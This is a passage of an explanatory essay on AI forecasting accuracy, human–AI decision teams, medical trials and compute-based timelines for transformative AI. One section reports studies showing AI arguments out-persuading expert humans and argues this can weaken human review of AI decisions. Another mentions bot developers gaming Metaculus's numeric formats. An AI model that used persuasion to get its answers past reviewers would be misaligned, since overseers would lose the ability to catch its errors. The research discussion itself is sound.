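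Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with how people performed in 2024. People's skill may not have changed much since then, but superforecasters now have AI tools for research. The institute also acknowledges that the comparison relies more on the difficulty adjustment as the 2024 results age. Dominus checked one way the adjustment could be unfair. Forecasters find it easier to improve on the market price when the market is uncertain, and the superforecasters had a different mix of certain and uncertain questions from the AI systems. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

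Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. The median of 39 forecasts captures some of the benefit of a team, because individual errors partly cancel out, but it can't include anything people would have learned from discussion. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by the start of December.

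### The market price as a shortcut

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points to the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. The superforecasters also saw the market prices on ForecastBench, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

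Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only copied the market price would score about 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. These scores are on the Brier Index, the institute's 0 to 100 scale. According to Good Judgment, constant 50% forecasts score 50 on it and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the tools and scaffolds of the tournament entries, typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it.

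Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, about 13 would look significantly better by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so it was harder to beat. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard still scored no better than they would have by copying it.

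Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median each beat the market if treated as the only entry tested, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends testing them this way because others had singled out both before the analysis began. This defence is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for scoring well on much of the same data.

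An AI system can have good judgement and still fail to beat the market. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement, and each price already combined many people's views. But a good score on these questions may reflect the crowd's judgement more than the system's.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast is poor evidence that the superforecasters' certainty was justified.

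Trading profits suggest that some AI systems can beat the market. According to The Economist, FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, by betting where its AI's forecast differed from the price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people are more likely to hear about traders who win than traders who lose. A record of every account that AI systems manage would be much better evidence.

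### FutureEval and the professionals

Metaculus recruits people for each new comparison in its FutureEval test, so the human baseline doesn't go out of date. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring round, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

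Metaculus compares a team of bots with the team of professionals. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer, so that a bot can't get into the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. For example, if the bots gave 60% to what happened and the professionals gave 66%, the score is about −9.5.

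| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave about 41% to an outcome that the professionals gave 50%. At −0.26, they gave 49.9%. The four scores from 2024 and 2025 show no clear improvement, but after that the gap between the bots and the professionals almost closed.

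The summer results came out on 1 December. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the teams were equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The estimated interval runs from −6.6 to 6.1. At one end, the bots would give 47% where the professionals gave 50%, and at the other they would give 53%. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is less precise.

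To show that the teams were equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to choose a margin in advance, such as two points either way, and ask enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside it. This would take at least ten times as many questions, because the interval narrows only with the square root of their number. Any test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would also need a margin chosen in advance and enough questions to fit the interval inside it.

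In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the average scores barely differed because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the chance of the professionals winning at least that many would have been below 1%. The scoring formula is very sensitive to bad misses. If the bots gave 1% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 10%, that question alone would move an average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, nearly twice the gap in spring.

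The bots' spring results also varied by question type. They scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice, but 3.47 on questions that asked for a number. These samples are small, and bots have a practical advantage on numeric questions because they submit forecasts through software, while people have to shape a curve on a screen. Some developers raised their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers, until Metaculus changed the format of the questions where it noticed this.

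The best people are still ahead individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots do much better in teams, but only with other strong bots. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The individual ranking adds up points, so it also depends on how many questions each forecaster answers. In spring a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the ten professionals, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

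### The Metaculus Cup

In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. No AI had won the seasonal contest before. The cup ranks entrants by total points, and they earn most by being closest to the right answer for longest. Entrants therefore do better if they start early, answer every question and update whenever there is news, all of which a bot can do day and night. In a cup with 50 questions, a bot that averaged 10 points on all of them would finish with 500 points, ahead of a person who averaged 20 points on 20 questions and finished with 400.

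Casual entrants can also make a ranking look more impressive than it is. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group. Differences in participation probably explain less of the summer result, because people competing for the top places had just as much reason to answer every question.

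Luck also affects the rankings. De Neufville's copy of the leaderboard from 20 August has AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place, so the order changed in the last two weeks. He compares cup results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A good scaffold may be cheap to build, or the best systems may be so similar that chance determines which one wins. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the ten leading bots were too close for Metaculus to say which was best.

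The cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, so an AI system can win it in the same summer that four professionals beat every bot in FutureEval.

### What short-range questions leave untested

The cup covers about four months, and the ForecastBench questions that have resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, as Good Judgment points out. Many decisions depend on what happens over years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told The Economist that human judgement still has an edge at that range, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously because good AI forecasters are too new. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says the ideal test would be to remove all knowledge of recent decades from a model and ask it to forecast them. However, a model that retained even a little modern knowledge could appear to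 have foresight.

Most questions in these contests are also about whether something will happen, while a person making a decision needs to know what will happen under each option. The mayor with a storm approaching would want to know the chance of deaths if she evacuates the town and if she doesn't. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when they tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions and were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

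Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the mayor. Towns that evacuate may have more storm deaths than towns that don't, because mayors order evacuations when storms are worse. A system could predict this pattern correctly without determining whether evacuation saves lives. To find out, we would have to see the same storm hit the same town twice, once with an evacuation and once without.

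The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. They can also compare how well AI systems handle ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same world. The game is easier to predict than real life, so the results will be useful only if the differences in performance between the three kinds of question are similar in both.

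## Whether people add anything to an AI's decisions

Even if AI systems forecast as well as the best people, a person with an AI's advice might do better than either alone, by accepting the good advice and overruling the bad. Many plans for keeping people in charge of AI depend on this. But the person has to recognise bad advice, and long before language models existed, psychologists had reason to doubt that people could.

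### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will stay out of jail on parole. In the clinical method, an expert reads the person's file and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, someone puts a few facts from the file into a formula whose weights come from past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found none in which the experts were clearly better than the formula.

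*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The formulas also tended to outperform more experienced experts. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview, where one might expect human insight to help most.

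The usual explanation is that people weigh the same evidence inconsistently. A psychologist may treat a prisoner's drinking as decisive on Monday and barely consider it in an identical file on Thursday, whereas a formula gives identical files the same answer. If her probabilities are right on average but vary randomly around the real chance with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that variation adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to her expected Brier score. Formulas that copy an expert's own weights often predict better than the expert does, because they apply those weights consistently.

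The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that group frequencies don't give an individual's chances. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, something in one boy's life may make his chance much lower. Meehl accepted that a person should overrule the formula when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But Meehl warned experts against finding such exceptions too often. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to settle the outcome, while an impression that a prisoner is sincere is none of these.

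Language models have narrowed this exception. A formula with five inputs can't account for a broken leg, but a language model can read about it in the professor's emails. People still have an advantage when they know something that nobody has written down or given to the AI.

### When overruling improves accuracy

Suppose an AI system classifies each of 1,000 patients as having a certain disease or not, and is right about 900 of them. A doctor reviews every answer and rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Because the question is yes or no, rejecting an answer reverses it. She therefore corrects 50 errors but introduces 90 new ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

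She is fairly good at spotting bad advice, since she is five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. She still lowers accuracy because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If she rejected only 2% of the right answers, she would spoil 18 of them and raise accuracy to 93.2%.

In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person rejects a share *w* of its wrong answers and *r* of its right ones, the team's accuracy is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. The person improves on the AI only if *w*/*r* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. With her original habits, the doctor would raise a 70% accurate system to 78% but lower a 99% accurate one to 89.6%. A person who corrects more errors than they introduce with one year's model can therefore make the next year's less accurate, without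 getting any worse at the job.

Overruling an AI is harder when there are many possible answers. A doctor who correctly rejects an AI's diagnosis still has to find the right one, and if she finds it only half the time, 50 correct rejections fix 25 errors. Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If most of her corrections catch missed cancers and most of her mistakes lead to an unnecessary scan, she could lower accuracy and still do patients good.

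### Experiments on human–AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This makes experiments that use different scales comparable.

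| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

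People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the team did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams seemed to do better than their stronger member, but there were only 34 results, so the gain could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation suits teams because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between the two answers.

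One of the experiments tested the same kind of participants, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. For every hundred reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its advice, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, people lose the ability to choose well between their own answer and the AI's in tasks where AI has overtaken them.

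The average loss is probably a little exaggerated. When people and AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has often had some luck, and the human-AI team is then compared with that lucky score. But this can't easily explain the large gap in results between tasks where AI was stronger and tasks where people were stronger.

Few of these experiments used generative AI, so their results are partly out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis using only experiments with generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results came with a measurement of AI alone, so most experiments in the field still can't show whether the person added anything. Teams did better when the person and the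 AI handled different parts of the task, but that comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has some of the most careful trials, but the best known of them is now out of date because it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without access to the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who had the model could have scored much higher by relying on it more.

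Later trials found that AI helped doctors more, though they still found no clear benefit from adding a doctor to the AI. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Goh and colleagues had a similar result in a second GPT-4 trial, on treatment decisions, where doctors with the model scored higher than doctors without it but took longer.

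Less skilled people usually gain the most from AI support. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that AI support raised correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists showed no significant improvement.

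Experts can still gain a lot on unfamiliar illnesses. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 doctors on 40 cases before and after they saw suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 59% to 83%. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the same cases a second time. All three studies compare doctors with and without AI, so a large gain may mean only that the doctors copied the AI's good answers.

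Copying an AI's answer is dangerous when the answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

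These figures correspond to *w* in the formula above. If an AI were right 90% of the time and the most experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of its errors, they would lower overall accuracy if they changed more than about 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. For the least experienced, the limit would be about 2%. In practice, radiologists might trust a system more or less after using it for years.

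Evidence from one hospital system suggests that radiologists' trust in AI can change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Meanwhile, the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, and patient deaths did not change. The radiologists may have learnt when the AI was reliable, or they may have had less time to question its findings.

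Radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot where the AI detected none. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of cases. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistakes, but treatment may have dissolved other clots by then, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random. Unlike a trial with known answers, hospital data often can't show who was right.

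### Whether AI can talk a reviewer round

A person who reviews an AI's answer usually sees its reasons too. *AI Consilium* notes that a model's explanations can affect whether doctors accept its advice, and recommends judging persuasiveness separately from correctness. If AI's arguments are more persuasive than people's, a reviewer could find it hard to reject even a bad answer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations in all. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the change in rating minus the change among participants who had chatted about something non-political.

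| Human persuaders | Average change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In an analysis that estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, this coaching reduced AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was not statistically significant.

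When the AI had to write at a debater's speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally sent about 294 words within a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted the conversation's effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

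In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Neither this test nor the earlier donation test settles whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is right.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision. But a reviewer who must approve a decision today has to do so before the effect can fade. Experts reviewing a case in their own field may resist persuasion better than members of the public discussing policy with a stranger, but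 the experiments didn't test experts.

A persuasive AI doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose an AI's arguments make the doctor in the earlier example half as likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. With the 90% accurate system, accuracy after her review would be 88% instead of 86%, so the arguments would help patients. With the 70% accurate system, it would be 74% instead of 78%. Weakening human review this way therefore does the most harm where the AI makes many mistakes that people could have caught.

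### Judgement in AI research

Researchers seldom have a finished answer to accept or reject. Much of their work is deciding which idea to pursue and when to abandon it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps on its own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then scored the agent's paper from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission.

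They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Of the researchers' collaborators who answered, nine out of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

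A separate AI reviewer also assessed the agents' drafts. It didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An AI reviewer that can recognise bad research might eventually be used to train agents to do better. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether theirs can recognise it, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

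Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan both co-wrote the study, and the result fits their view that AI will change research gradually. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and a second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

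### Choosing the question and answering for the result

In nearly all these experiments, people had done part of the work before the AI started. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators chose the research questions and helped set the budgets. In a trial with written cases, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials use such material, whereas doctors in a consultation form their first ideas while still gathering information. An AI that beats doctors on written cases may have no advantage if it receives a poor description of the patient. It may also ask better questions than they do, but written cases don't test that.

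A score also assumes a goal. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that marking schemes often penalise a missing test more than an unnecessary one. A language model can therefore score well by listing every test in the textbook, while a doctor with a short appointment and a limited budget has to choose. Nine primary care doctors in that study used AI recommendations selectively. Their adherence to recommended practice rose to 70%, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. Deciding how much money and waiting time a slightly lower risk of missing a disease is worth requires a value judgement, as does the mayor's comparison between a flood and an evacuation.

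None of the experiments measures who answers for a bad decision either, though people may care about that as well as accuracy. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2025 study by Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch that asked people in six countries about ten kinds of decision, from layoffs to family holidays. Majorities generally preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm, and explaining how algorithms work changed few minds, especially among older people. The researchers say this preference may weaken as people get more used to algorithms.

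## How a date for transformative AI is calculated

Tests of current systems show only what AI can do now. To calculate a date for transformative AI, a forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, projects its growth, and decides how high it must get before transformative AI arrives. If the quantity now stands at *N*, grows by a factor of *g* each year and has to reach *T*, the wait in years is log(*T*/*N*) ÷ log(*g*). Forecasters can measure *N* and *g*, at least roughly, but they have to guess *T* because there is no transformative AI to measure.

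Forecasters have mostly used two quantities: the computation available for training AI, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Biological anchors

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most influential forecast based on computation is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took about 10²³ FLOP.

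Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. The largest was all the computation that animal brains have done since they first evolved, on the reasoning that this process eventually produced human intelligence. For the smaller estimates, she started from the computing power of one human brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of similar power. That depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that learns to complete sentences gets feedback within seconds, but one that learns to run research projects might get feedback only after months and so need far more computation. Cotra weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them.

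Cotra then projected how much companies would spend on training, how far the price of computation would fall, and how much less computation they would need as algorithms improved. Together these trends determine how fast effective compute grows. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. Because Cotra used a range of possible requirements, she got a range of dates, with a median around 2050 and about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

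### Why the forecast now looks too late

Most forecasters now expect AGI sooner than that. In his 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s and asks where Cotra's calculation went wrong. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023 to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

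| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3, and 3.6 appears in both columns by coincidence. Spending and prices were close to the forecast, but companies also lengthened their training runs, which the model did not include. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error.

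Cotra took her figure for progress in algorithms mainly from one paper, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. At her rate of 30% a year, the requirement halves about every 32 months.

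Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance was easy, and researchers had already found most of the possible savings in compute, but many more remained to be found at the frontier of AI. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

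A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or 21.6 years, which gives late 2041 when counting from 2020. At 10.7-fold, it takes 11.7 years, which gives late 2031. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. The report's full model spreads its probability over many possible gaps instead of using just one.

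By the same formula, Cotra's strange biological estimates distorted her forecast less than critics feared. If a transformative model needs a hundred times more computation than she thought, the wait grows by only 3.6 years at the growth rate she expected and by 1.9 years at the measured rate. Alexander reports that her model's dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that has to plan over hours or days.

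When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI was 2030. Alexander takes this as a success for the method, since correcting two inputs brings it into line with current forecasts. But those forecasts could all be wrong too. Crox's correction shows that people can measure *g* much better than they did in 2020, but *T* is as uncertain as before, because nobody has found out whether 10³⁵ FLOP, or any other amount, is enough.

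### Three objections to Cotra's model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to discover a new way of building AI, which would make any calculation based on the old way irrelevant. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander concludes that no such discovery has happened yet. The one notable change he counts since 2020 is that, around 2024, companies began to let models do much more computation while answering a question. Cotra's model didn't cover this, but he considers the change too small to explain her error.

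Yudkowsky also argued that transformative AI would arrive before 2050. Either the existing approach would work well enough to produce it by then, or it would be too slow and researchers would look for a better one, which they would probably find in time. This argument has held up better than his expectation of a new approach, because it holds if either possibility comes true.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model rested on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips. If chips keep improving for long enough, computation will eventually reach any given level. This reliance has mattered little so far, because the trend has lasted and companies have also spent far more on computation. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms, where the largest error turned out to be, rested on a single paper about image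 recognition.

Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more technical criticism that Cotra had used single values for the efficiency of algorithms and the price of computation, though she was very unsure of both. In the simplified calculation, a forecaster who thought 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold equally likely would have given equal odds to 2033 and late 2041. Using only the lower figure leaves out the earlier date. Partly for this reason, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

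### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures ability more directly. METR combined three sets of tasks to put six years of models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one set has 66 steps in software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while another has research problems on which most experts make some progress in 8 hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, so only the shortest tasks could measure its ability.

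Lee gives the following points from METR's series.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The growth rate depends on the starting point. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled every 4.7 months on average, but between o1 and Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR also noted at the time that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but that estimate was based on only six models. METR (2026) revised the test in January as Time Horizon 1.1 and found a doubling time of about 3 months since 2024.

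These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, and counting 40 working hours a week and 2,000 a year, they give:

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 3 weeks | mid-2030 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 19 weeks | mid-2028 |
| 3 months | 256-fold | 18 months | end of 2027 |

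The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4 months. Even so, the result was high enough that Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, reconsidered a forecast she had made a month earlier.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks at the time were hard enough for the strongest models to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond them. The estimate of that length then depends on the shape of the curve METR chose to fit, and a few lucky successes can move it by many hours.

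The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, in a comment that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November extend the range of the measurement, but Newsroom America says the human times for these are also estimates.

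Even with a precise time horizon, forecasters must assume how long a horizon transformative AI requires before they can give a date for it. Second Thoughts stresses that METR's original study reveals little about AGI, although many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

### The AI Futures Project's model

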